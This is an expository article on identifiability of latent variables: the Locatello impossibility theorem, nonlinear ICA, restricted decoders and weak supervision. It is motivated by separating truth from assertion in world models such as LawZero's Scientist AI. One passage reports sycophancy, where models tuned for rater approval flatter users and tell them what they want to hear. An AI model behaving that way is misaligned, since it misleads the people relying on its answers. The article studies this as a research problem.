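# The Impossibility of Unsupervised Disentanglement and the Separation of Truth from Assertion in World Models

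## Truth, assertion and the latent variables of a world model

AI systems trained on text learn about the world largely from what people have said about it. People are often mistaken and sometimes lie, so such a system needs some way to distinguish what is true from what people say. Whether it can do this from the text alone is a question about *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain its data but that do not appear directly in the data.

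A manufacturer states in a safety data sheet that compound C is safe. A toxicologist repeats the claim in a review article, a journalist quotes the toxicologist, and a few hundred people post it on forums. The data include no toxicity test. A model that learns from these records has to account for why they all make the same claim. Perhaps the compound is safe and these people found out. Perhaps the toxicologist relied on the manufacturer and the journalist on the toxicologist, and nobody checked. The manufacturer may also know of a problem and have reason to hide it. The records fit all of these explanations, but only the first requires the compound to be safe.

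The statement "compound C is safe" is vague. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) admit into their model only statements that are either true or false, so this one would need to specify a dose, a population and a kind of harm to qualify. It is used here as shorthand for a statement with those details.

### Models that explain their data

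A *generative model* describes the probabilistic process that produces data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) set out the usual two steps. The model first draws latent variables *z* from a distribution *P(z)*, then draws an observation *x* from *P(x|z)*, the distribution of observations given those latents. In their experiments, *x* is an image and *z* holds properties such as an object's shape and position. For compound C, *x* is the text of the records, and *z* covers whether the compound is safe and what each author believed and wanted.

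A *world model* is a generative model whose latent variables represent the state and workings of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research proposal for safer AI, uses the term for a component that generates causal theories to explain observations. One theory about compound C might trace a causal chain from the compound's chemistry to a laboratory result, then to the toxicologist's opinion, and then to the review article. Language models, which engineers first train to predict the next word, have no such separate component.

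The *prior* is the probability that a model gives to a theory before it takes the data into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

*P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)*

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how probable the data are if the theory is true. The second is the prior, which in the 2025 proposal favours short theories. Each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

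What a model should conclude from a set of assertions depends on its account of the people who wrote them, which is also latent. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that compound C is safe is 0.5, and that an author calls a compound safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not. If three authors investigated independently and all call C safe, the probability rises to about 0.96. If the second and third merely copied the first, the same three sentences are only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 0.75. If they copied a manufacturer who would have called C safe either way, the probability stays at 0.5.

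More data can solve this problem only if the model's latent variables are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine them up to harmless relabelling, such as a change in their order. Identifiability fails when there are *equivalent models*, which give the observed data the same probability but assign different meanings or values to the latent variables.

If the authors in a field always agree with one another and call 60 percent of compounds safe, at least two models fit their records. In the first, 60 percent of compounds are safe and the authors are always right. In the second, only 30 percent are safe, and the authors call all of those safe along with three in seven of the rest. Both models predict the same records, however many compounds the authors review. But once the authors have called compound C safe, the probability that it is safe is 1 under the first model and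 one half under the second. Real authors disagree, and their disagreements can help show who is reliable, so truth is harder to separate from assertion in this example than in most real cases.

*Disentanglement* is a property of a model's learned variables. Locatello and colleagues note that it has no single accepted formal definition, but the common intuition is that a change in one underlying factor should change only one factor in the learned representation. Suppose an advertising campaign persuades people that compound C is safe without changing its chemistry. In a disentangled model, only the variable for belief changes, whereas in an entangled model the variable for safety changes too. The comparison has to hold the compound fixed because truth ordinarily influences belief. A run of poisonings, for example, would be evidence about the compound's safety and would also change people's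 minds.

When several models fit the data equally well, an *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one over the others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that such biases may be enough in practice, because some models may naturally settle on the solution that separates the real factors. One such bias, a preference for short theories, favours a theory in which the safety of compound C explains all the records over one with a separate motive for every author. But "everyone copied the manufacturer" is also a short theory, so this preference does not automatically lead to the truth about the compound.

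*Weak supervision* supplies partial information about the factors themselves, such as a few labels or pairs of observations known to share a factor. For example, a laboratory might test twenty compounds out of a thousand. Its results would serve as *anchor records*, observations whose link to the truth of a claim is fixed in advance and not learned from what people say. Or a researcher might pair articles on compound C from before and after the advertising campaign, and tell the learner that the compound was the same throughout. These pairs contain no test result, so they would supply only the information that one factor stayed the same while another may have changed.

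### The statement, the belief and the fact

In everyday speech, "they say it's safe" can refer to a sentence somebody wrote, an opinion somebody holds, or, loosely, the compound itself. A world model needs a separate quantity for each.

| Quantity | For compound C | Do the data show it? | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded statement | The manufacturer's data sheet contains the sentence "compound C is safe" | Yes | The document itself |
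| Assertion latent | The manufacturer's chemists believe that compound C is safe, or would say so if asked | No | What they wrote elsewhere, to whom, and what they stood to gain |
| Truth latent | Compound C is safe | No, unless the data include a decisive test | Toxicity tests, and statements by people in a position to know |

Bengio and colleagues use the term *communication act* for a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date. The record does not state that what the source said is true, so it can be correct even when the statement is false. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. He was wrong, but it is a fact that he wrote it. They distinguish the world itself from what agents chose to say about it, which is what text records.

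The *assertion latent* is the model's variable for what speakers believe or would say about a claim. What people say can differ from what they believe, and not only when they lie. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a football pundit who understates his confidence to protect his credibility in case he is wrong. Here the latent covers both belief and speech because both are facts about speakers, not about the compound. Bengio and colleagues class beliefs, thoughts and intentions as unobservable, so a model can at best infer how probable they are.

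The *truth latent* is the model's variable for whether the claim is true. It is often hidden only by circumstance. A laboratory could test compound C tomorrow, and the result would be a *factual statement*, meaning one about the world rather than about a speaker. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded, extends "factual statement" to hypotheses about the world, whose truth the model has to infer. "Compound C is safe" can therefore have the form of a factual statement before anyone knows whether it is true.

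The state of the world influences what people believe. What they write depends on their beliefs, but also on money, fear, habit and other people's writing. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treated the truth of X as one potential cause of somebody writing X, and the writer's intentions as another. Text is informative about the world only because truth influences belief. That influence also makes truth and belief hard to separate as latents, since they have the same value on most everyday matters.

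### What goes wrong when belief stands in for truth

Suppose a model has a variable labelled "compound C is safe", but its value follows what people believe about compound C. Variables of this kind give correct answers about the boiling point of water and the capital of France, because nearly everyone is right about those, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal few errors. The fault appears only where the speakers are wrong or have a reason to mislead.

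A model that does not separate truth from assertion reports consensus as fact. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of text declaring that the Earth is flat. Training on that text without a later correction would produce models that output this claim, and every additional copy would make the problem worse. The same error can occur with more plausible claims. If one optimistic data sheet prompts four hundred forum posts, a model that counts the posts as independent findings will assign near certainty to a claim that rests on a single source with a stake in it. Divided opinion can also mislead a model. If 70 percent of authors call compound C safe, a variable that tracks opinion may settle near 0.7, which measures the view's popularity rather than the probability that it is true.

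The probabilities inside a language model do not help directly because, as LawZero explains, they measure how likely one sequence of words is to follow another, not how likely a claim is to be true. Asking the model to be honest is not enough either. The 2025 proposal considers placing the instruction "only make true statements" at the start of a text that a model is to continue. People given that instruction sometimes still say false things, by mistake or to deceive, and a model that imitates human text well will reproduce this.

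A model's answers can also reflect what its *listeners* expect. After the first stage of training, developers commonly adjust a model to produce answers that human raters approve of. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), observes that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than true text. He gives this as an explanation of *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree. Given the same evidence about compound C, a sycophantic model might reassure the manufacturer's sales manager and share a worried parent's alarm. Its answer follows what an obliging speaker would say to that person, which is still a fact about speech even when it differs from the general consensus.

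AI safety researchers call a closely related problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a model to report what it has inferred about the world when its training data directly record only things like what people would say. The difference between the two matters most for claims on which people have no settled view or are wrong, which are also the claims for which an independent estimate would be most useful.

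### Scientist AI

One current research programme depends on separating the two latents. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build *Scientist AI*, a system intended to estimate the probability that statements are true without having goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to check the actions of other AI systems. Its designers plan to rewrite the training data to mark each record as a factual observation or a communication act, which they call *contextualization*, and to make the model treat the truth of every asserted claim as a latent variable. Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements for contextualization but not yet a finished algorithm. According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the programme in September 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported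 in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

If this system is to judge whether compound C will harm someone, its variable for "compound C is safe" has to be about the compound itself. A special syntax for facts cannot guarantee that by itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the intended meaning must come from the broader pattern of evidence and not from the wording alone. When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hard, Bengio said that the meaning of a latent variable could drift into something else. He had arguments against this possibility but could not completely rule it out. Locatello and colleagues had earlier proved that no method can recover the separate factors behind arbitrary data without inductive biases or some form of supervision. The open question is which assumptions or supervision would keep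 the truth latent and the assertion latent apart in a model that learns mostly from human statements.

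## The 2019 impossibility theorem

By 2018 several research groups had published methods that appeared to recover factors such as an object's shape and position from unlabelled images. Locatello and colleagues could prove that no method can do this for arbitrary data, so some inductive bias had to be helping. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), says the group planned to identify this bias and eventually build a better method around it. Their 2019 conference paper therefore contains both a short theorem and a very large experiment.

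### What the theorem states

Let *z* be a list of *d* latent variables, with *d* > 1, and suppose that their joint distribution *P* has a density that factorises:

*p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)*

Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues states that there is then an infinite family of bijective functions *f*, each mapping the support of *z* onto itself, with two properties:

- *∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0* for almost every *u* and for all *i* and *j*;
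- *P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u)* for every *u* in the support.

The support is the set of values that *z* can take. A bijective function is reversible, so *f(z)* carries the same information as *z*. The condition on the derivatives means that each new variable responds to a change in any of the old ones, which the paper calls complete entanglement. The condition on the probabilities means that the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are just as independent of each other.

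The theorem assumes more than one factor because a single factor has no other factor to mix with. It assumes a density because the proof treats each factor as a continuous quantity, in which no single value has positive probability. A yes-or-no variable, such as whether compound C is safe, has no density, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

The factorised density means that the factors are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. The theorem shows that independence is not enough to identify the factors, although many methods tried to find them by searching for independent variables. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors but expected a similar result for dependent ones. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) reports that Khemakhem and colleagues have since extended the impossibility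 to any prior that does not depend on a further observed variable, such as time.

So far the theorem concerns only latent variables. It can be connected to data by constructing a second model from any generative model with latent variables *z*. The second model draws *ẑ* from the same prior, computes *z = f⁻¹(ẑ)*, and then draws *x* from *P(x|z)* as the first does. Both models give every observation the same probability. But if a learned representation has one variable for each factor in *z*, changing any one variable of *ẑ* will generally change all the representation's variables, so the representation is disentangled with respect to the first model and entangled with respect to the second.

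A learner trained only on *x* will produce the same representation whichever model generated the data, and that representation can be right for at most one of them, however much data there is. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the nearest examples converges on the best answer as the data grow without limit.

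Locatello and colleagues stress that an inductive bias in the model can overcome this impossibility only if the solution it favours matches the real factors behind the data.

### Two Gaussian factors turned by 45 degrees

The simplest case has two factors with normal (Gaussian) distributions. Suppose that a program draws pictures of a disc, with *z₁* setting its size and *z₂* its brightness. In suitable units, both are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

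*ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2*  and  *ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2*

Both are normal with mean 0, because they are sums of independent normal variables with mean 0. Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. The joint density shows the same thing at once:

*p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)*

This depends only on the distance from the origin. Turning the axes leaves that distance alone, since *ẑ₁² + ẑ₂² = z₁² + z₂²*.

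A different program could therefore draw *ẑ₁* and *ẑ₂* from standard normal distributions, set the size to *(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2* and the brightness to *(ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2*, and produce every picture with the same probability as the original. No one could tell from the pictures, however many there were, which program made them. Yet the latent variables are thoroughly mixed, since none of the four derivatives (1/√2, −1/√2, 1/√2 and 1/√2) is zero. If the size goes from 0 to 1 while the brightness stays at 0, *ẑ₁* and *ẑ₂* both go from 0 to about 0.71.

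People find size and brightness the more natural description. That preference comes from them and not from the distribution of pictures, so it is an inductive bias. Other rotation angles work equally well, except for multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or reverse their signs. Since there are infinitely many angles, there are infinitely many equivalent models.

### How the proof extends this to other distributions

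Rotation changes most distributions. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond. Locatello and colleagues avoid this change by converting the factors to normal variables, rotating those, and converting back.

1. Replace each factor with its percentile: *gᵢ(v) = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ)*. Whatever distribution the factor had, its percentile is uniform between 0 and 1.
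2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable: *hᵢ(v) = ψ⁻¹(vᵢ)*, where *ψ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. There are now *d* independent standard normal variables. Nothing has mixed yet, because *g* and *h* treat each factor separately.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix *A* that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects without changing any length, so the result is again *d* independent standard normal variables, but each of them now depends on all the factors.
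4. Apply *h⁻¹* and then *g⁻¹* to return every variable to its original distribution.

The complete function is

*f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))*

The proof also has to show that a suitable matrix exists for every *d*. Choose a number *α* between 0 and ½, and let *v* be the vector with first entry √*α* and every other entry √((1 − *α*)/(*d* − 1)). Since *v* has length 1, the matrix *A = I − 2vvᵀ* is orthogonal. Its off-diagonal entries are *−2vᵢvⱼ* and its diagonal entries are *1 − 2vᵢ²*, and none of them is zero. Each choice of *α* gives a different matrix, and so a different *f*.

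By the chain rule, the derivative of *fᵢ* with respect to *uⱼ* is *Aᵢⱼ* multiplied by derivatives of the one-variable conversions. None of these factors is zero, except possibly on a set of values with probability zero, so every output depends on every input.

With two uniform factors, for example, the point (0.5, 0.5) has normal values (0, 0), which rotation leaves unchanged, so it converts back to (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.9, 0.5) has normal values (1.28, 0). A 45-degree rotation turns these into (0.91, 0.91), which convert back to (0.82, 0.82). Raising only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore moves both new variables from 0.5 to 0.82, even though they are still uniform and independent.

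### Nonlinear independent component analysis

Statisticians had long known about the Gaussian case from factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a smaller number of hidden ones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review this history. If *n* independent standard normal factors pass through an orthogonal matrix *U* to give the data *x*, the density of the data is

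*p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖x‖²/2)*

The matrix has dropped out of the formula, so no amount of data can reveal it.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) avoids this problem when the mixing is linear. In the standard example, several people talk at once in a room, and several microphones each record a different blend of their voices. ICA assumes that the original signals are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. Blends of independent signals are, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so an algorithm can recover the voices, up to their order and loudness, by looking for the least Gaussian combinations.

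The method fails if the mixing can be any smooth reversible function, for a reason Georges Darmois showed in 1952. For example, people's heights and weights are dependent, but we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two can be taken as independent components of the data. Starting instead from weight, or from some formula that combines height and weight, would give another independent pair. As *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes, components found this way need not be meaningfully related to the true sources.

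Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the point by showing that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and they constructed families of them. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes two standard ways to build such false solutions. One is Darmois's construction, and the other uses a function that mixes the sources but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The *f* in the 2019 theorem is a function of the second kind.

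Hyvärinen and colleagues call the 2019 theorem "a slight variation" on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues wrote that the impossibility was "perhaps unsurprisingly" true, and said the main novelty was an explicit construction in which the two sets of latent variables are completely entangled. Complete entanglement is a stronger property than having more than one solution. In the example of height and weight, Darmois's construction keeps height as one of the components, whereas the 2019 function mixes every factor.

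The theorem is also easy to apply because *f* acts only on the latent variables. The step from latents to data can be noisy, and the data can have far more dimensions than the latents, as images do. The basic form of nonlinear ICA, by contrast, assumes a noiseless, reversible mixture with as many observed variables as sources.

The theorem was influential partly because machine learning researchers were rapidly publishing disentanglement methods, and many of their models assumed Gaussian latent variables, which brings back even the old rotation problem. The paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The mathematics still stands, and *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) restates as background that ICA is not identifiable for arbitrarily large classes of functions and distributions.

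### The experiment with 12,000 models

A theorem about arbitrary data does not settle how methods perform on the data people actually use. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six methods that were then leading the field. All six were variants of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. An encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latent variables, and a decoder turns latent variables back into an image. Training maximises

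*E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))*

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder's distribution *q(z|x)* for departing from a prior with independent variables. A plain VAE sets *β* to 1, and β-VAE sets it higher. AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information through the latent variables during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on statistical dependence among the latents, while DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the correlations between them towards zero.

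The researchers ran each of the six methods at six strengths of its penalty, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of images, for a total of 12,600 combinations. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. The network architecture, the optimiser and the number of latent variables (ten) stayed the same. The images showed simple shapes, cars, toys and three-dimensional scenes. One set had the shapes on patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

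They scored the trained models with six metrics of disentanglement. One measures how well a simple classifier can tell from the latent variables which factor was held fixed across a batch of images. Another measures how much more the most informative latent variable reveals about a factor than the second most informative one does. All the metrics except Modularity broadly agreed with each other, though more closely on some data sets than on others.

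On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best.

As intended, stronger penalties generally made latent values sampled from the encoder less correlated. But researchers usually use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and correlations among the means tended to increase with stronger penalties, except in DIP-VAE-I.

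Some of the thousands of models were good, but nobody could have identified them without labels. Every disentanglement metric needs either many labelled images or access to the process that generated the images. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no clear relationship with disentanglement.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" also tested whether a method's settings could be chosen on one data set and used on another. It compared a model trained with the chosen settings against a model picked at random, and counted how often the chosen one did at least as well. This happened in 80.7 percent of trials when the data set and the metric stayed the same, 59.3 percent when only the data set changed, and 54.9 percent when both changed, which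 is not much better than chance. The 80.7 percent result is of little practical use because it requires labels for the data set whose factors are supposed to be unknown.

The last part of the study tested researchers' earlier claim that a disentangled representation would let later systems learn from fewer examples. The group trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. On some data sets they did reach higher accuracy overall, but the scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains, whether or not it is disentangled.

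That negative result has held up less well than the others. The 2019 paper cautioned that few of its models were well disentangled and that it had not tested uses such as fairness. The 2020 commentary cites later work that found disentanglement useful for fairness, abstract visual reasoning and data from real robots. Locatello's thesis calls the evidence for fairness and abstract visual reasoning convincing.

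Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) enlarged the study in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, training over 14,000 models on eight data sets, and reached the same main conclusions. Both studies tested one generation of VAEs, with one type of network, on mostly synthetic images whose factors were independent and took a limited number of discrete values. Such factors have no density, so Theorem 1 does not strictly apply to them. The experiments therefore show how these methods behaved but do not test the theorem.

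### Restricted models that need no labels

The theorem does not restrict the decoder, the function that maps latent variables to data. If the true decoder is *g* and a function *f* entangles the latents, the entangled model needs the decoder *g ∘ f⁻¹*, which undoes *f* and then applies *g*. This may be a much stranger function than *g*. A learner with good reason to rule it out can reject the entangled model, even though both models fit the data equally well.

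Linear ICA already works this way, by considering only linear decoders. When the factors are Gaussian, *f* is a rotation, and composing a linear decoder with the inverse rotation gives another linear decoder, so the restriction doesn't rule out the entangled model. When the factors are uniform, *f* has to be nonlinear to mix them while keeping their distribution. The entangled decoder is then nonlinear too, and the restriction excludes it. Later researchers have looked for restrictions weaker than linearity.

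Horan and colleagues assume *local isometry*, meaning that a small change in the latent variables produces a change of equal size in the data. Formally, the decoder's Jacobian *J* (its matrix of partial derivatives) satisfies *JᵀJ = I* everywhere. If *g* and *g ∘ f⁻¹* both meet this condition, *f* must also preserve small distances, so it can only be a rigid movement such as a shift, rotation or reflection. If the factors are also sufficiently non-Gaussian, linear ICA can undo the rotation. The theorem still holds if each factor is rescaled separately, for example by measuring it on a logarithmic scale.

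Their algorithm follows the same two steps. It first estimates the shape of the data around each image from its nearest neighbours, and joins these estimates into coordinates that are correct up to a linear transformation. ICA then separates the factors. The researchers tested the algorithm on eight sets of realistic images from a generator called StyleGAN, each with two known factors. For pictures of a cat that varied in fur colour and pose, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders they tried. The algorithm took under ten seconds, while the autoencoders took over an hour.

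Horan and colleagues do not claim to have tested the autoencoders exhaustively, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the algorithm's success. They also had 3,000 images for only two factors. Their guarantee assumes unlimited data, and they warn that sampling noise can mislead methods of this type when the images are sparser.

Local isometry is also a strong assumption. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that when there are as many observed variables as factors, it allows only linear functions (plus a constant). It allows nonlinear functions for images only because images have many more pixels than factors.

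**Separate effects on the data.** A looser condition requires only that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions:

*(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0  for i ≠ j*

The size of each factor's effect may differ and may vary from place to place. Gresele and colleagues introduced this condition in *Independent mechanism analysis* and showed that it rules out certain false solutions, including some of Darmois's. For a time, full identifiability proofs covered only narrower classes, such as *conformal* functions, which preserve all angles. In three or more dimensions, smooth conformal functions from a space to itself are a very small family.

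*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) extends the proof to general functions in which the factors have perpendicular effects. It adds technical conditions, including one that any interaction between factors must already be visible when the factors vary one at a time. Under these conditions, if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, unlabelled data determine them up to order and rescaling.

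Simon and colleagues also have a result for dependent factors, which further assumes that all combinations of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. For example, the position of a ball on a rectangular pitch can be described by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects, so that condition does not distinguish them. Only the first meets the further assumption, because every pair of distances along the sides gives a point on the pitch, while some pairs of direction and distance would put the ball outside it. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, though a high altitude can occur with a high temperature, as in a heated room on a mountain.

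In their main experiment, they trained 720 *normalizing flows*, networks that learn a reversible function from latents to data, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Flows with an added penalty for effects that were not perpendicular often came close to recovering them exactly, even when the factors were dependent. The researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real data satisfy those assumptions.

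Hyvärinen and colleagues list several other restrictions. In 2022, Kivva and colleagues proved an identifiability result for decoders that are *piecewise affine*, or made of flat pieces joined together, as many common neural networks are. Moran and colleagues instead limited how many observed variables a single factor can influence. Another way around the theorem is to supply more than independent samples, such as time series, paired observations or a few labels.

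Simon and colleagues also address the question Locatello's group began with, which is what bias lets VAEs disentangle factors at all. A prior with independent latent variables, the usual explanation, is not enough, because ordinary flows have the same kind of prior and do not disentangle. Unlike flows, VAEs have an encoder that adds separate, uncorrelated noise to each latent variable, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the decoder towards giving those variables perpendicular effects. To test whether this noise explains the disentanglement, Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder that was not restricted to uncorrelated noise and left everything else unchanged. Its average on a standard disentanglement score over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on a set of simple shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on a set of three-dimensional scenes. The bias therefore helps, but it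 does not reliably produce disentanglement, since individual runs of the original β-VAE still varied widely.

Simon and colleagues describe their results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Horan and colleagues say that their own results do not contradict the theorem, and this describes both sets of results better, because Locatello and colleagues ruled out success only without inductive biases. The assumption that factors have perpendicular effects is an inductive bias, though a much more general one than a list of the factors to look for.

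The remaining disagreement is about how often such assumptions hold for the factors people care about. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of what makes something a distinct factor, but some ordinary factors lack this property. In a photograph of a room, a brighter lamp and a paler wall both lighten the same pixels, so their effects are far from perpendicular, even though the lamp's brightness and the wall's color are clearly distinct factors.

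Data can count against an assumption if no model that satisfies it fits, but a good fit is weaker evidence in its favour. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that almost any smooth data set has a description that approximately preserves small distances, and that their method succeeds only if this description matches the real factors. They could check this because they had generated the images themselves. In the experiment with flows, the models that recovered the factors and those that did not fitted the data equally well, and could be told apart only by comparing them with the known factors.

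## How weak supervision makes latent factors recoverable

Horan, Simon and their colleagues avoided the 2019 theorem by restricting the decoder. The alternative is to keep the decoder flexible and give the learner more than independent, unlabelled observations. An entangled model can produce every image with the right probability and still predict other things incorrectly, such as the labels on a few of the images, the differences between successive video frames, or how images vary from one setting to another.

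### Labels, matched pairs and rankings

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) work out what several kinds of weak supervision can guarantee. They treat each kind as extra data, so a learner has to reproduce the joint distribution of the images and the extra data, not only that of the images.

- *Restricted labelling* gives the values of some of the factors along with each image.
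- *Match pairing* gives two images that share a known set of factors, without giving the values. It is easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.
- *Rank pairing* gives two images and says which has the higher value of a factor, for example which object is larger.

The guarantees are stated in terms of two properties that make up disentanglement. Suppose the latent variable *z₁* is meant to represent the size of an object in a picture. It is *consistent* with size if the size stays the same whenever *z₁* does, even if the other latents change. It is *restricted* to size if changing *z₁* alone changes nothing but the size. It disentangles size if it has both properties.

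Formally, let *g* be the learned generator, let *mᵢ* be a perfect measurement of the true factor *i*, and let the subscript −*i* stand for everything except *i*. Consistency means that

*E[(mᵢ(g(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − mᵢ(g(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)))²] = 0*

where *z₋ᵢ* and *z′₋ᵢ* are separate draws of the other latents, given the same *zᵢ*. Restrictiveness keeps the other latents and redraws *zᵢ*:

*E[‖m₋ᵢ(g(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − m₋ᵢ(g(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ))‖²] = 0*

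Neither definition requires the factors to be independent. A trained model can also have one of the two properties without the other. In a public library of trained models, Shu and colleagues found one with a latent that always gave the same object colour for the same value but also changed the type of object. In another model, a latent changed only the object's colour, but the colour it produced depended on the other latents.

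Both properties extend to sets of factors. Write *C(I)* if the latents for the set *I* are consistent with those factors, and *R(I)* if they are restricted to them. Shu and colleagues prove the following rules, which they call a calculus of disentanglement:

- *C(I)* is equivalent to *R* for all the factors outside *I*.
- *C(I)* does not imply *R(I)*, and *R(I)* does not imply *C(I)*.
- *C(I)* and *C(J)* together imply *C(I ∪ J)* and *C(I ∩ J)*. The same holds for *R*.
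- If *C* holds for every single factor, or *R* does, then the model disentangles all the factors.

The last rule follows from the others. With three factors, *C(2)* and *C(3)* imply *C({2, 3})*, which is equivalent to *R(1)*. Together with *C(1)*, this disentangles the first factor, and the same argument works for the other two.

Some of these rules also require, roughly, that one can move between possible combinations of factor values by changing one set of factors at a time. This condition fails if, for example, every object is either large and red or small and blue.

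### Why labels for one factor may not isolate it

Labels, matched pairs and rankings for a factor all guarantee consistency with that factor, provided that the learner matches the distribution of the extended data. None of them guarantees restrictiveness, which Shu and colleagues prove with a counterexample. It can be illustrated with pictures of a coloured dot in a round dish, each labelled with the dot's hue. The hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and the dot is equally likely to be anywhere in the dish, whatever its hue.

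The true generator sets the hue to *z₁* and the position to *(z₂, z₃)*. A rival generator also sets the hue to *z₁*, but it rotates the position by the angle *z₁*:

*position = (z₂ cos z₁ − z₃ sin z₁, z₂ sin z₁ + z₃ cos z₁)*

Rotating a uniformly filled disc leaves it uniformly filled, so each labelled picture is as likely under one generator as under the other. But in the rival generator, with *(z₂, z₃)* fixed at (0.5, 0), changing *z₁* from 0 to 90 degrees moves the dot from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) as well as changing its hue. *z₁* is therefore consistent with hue but not restricted to it. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they would also describe only the hue.

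Pairs of pictures that share a position would rule out the rival. If the rival kept *(z₂, z₃)* fixed and redrew the hue, the dot would move, but in the real pairs it stays in place. In the calculus, these pairs guarantee consistency for position, which is equivalent to restrictiveness for hue.

A learner might still choose the true generator because it is simpler. Shu and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of help by defining supervision as *sufficient* only if a single learning algorithm succeeds for every data-generating process in the class under study. An algorithm that favours some of these processes will fail on others, so any success that meets the definition comes from the supervision and not from inductive bias.

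They tested their predictions on five sets of images with *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network generates images while another tries to tell them from real ones. On Shapes3D, a set of pictures of coloured objects in a room, they trained 864 models with supervision aimed at particular factors. As predicted, labels, rankings and pairs sharing one factor gave the highest consistency for that factor, and pairs differing in one factor gave the highest restrictiveness. They also combined sets of pairs in which several factors changed at once, to isolate the factor the sets had in common. This worked in five of six cases, and they traced the exception to a training setting that kept the GAN from matching the data.

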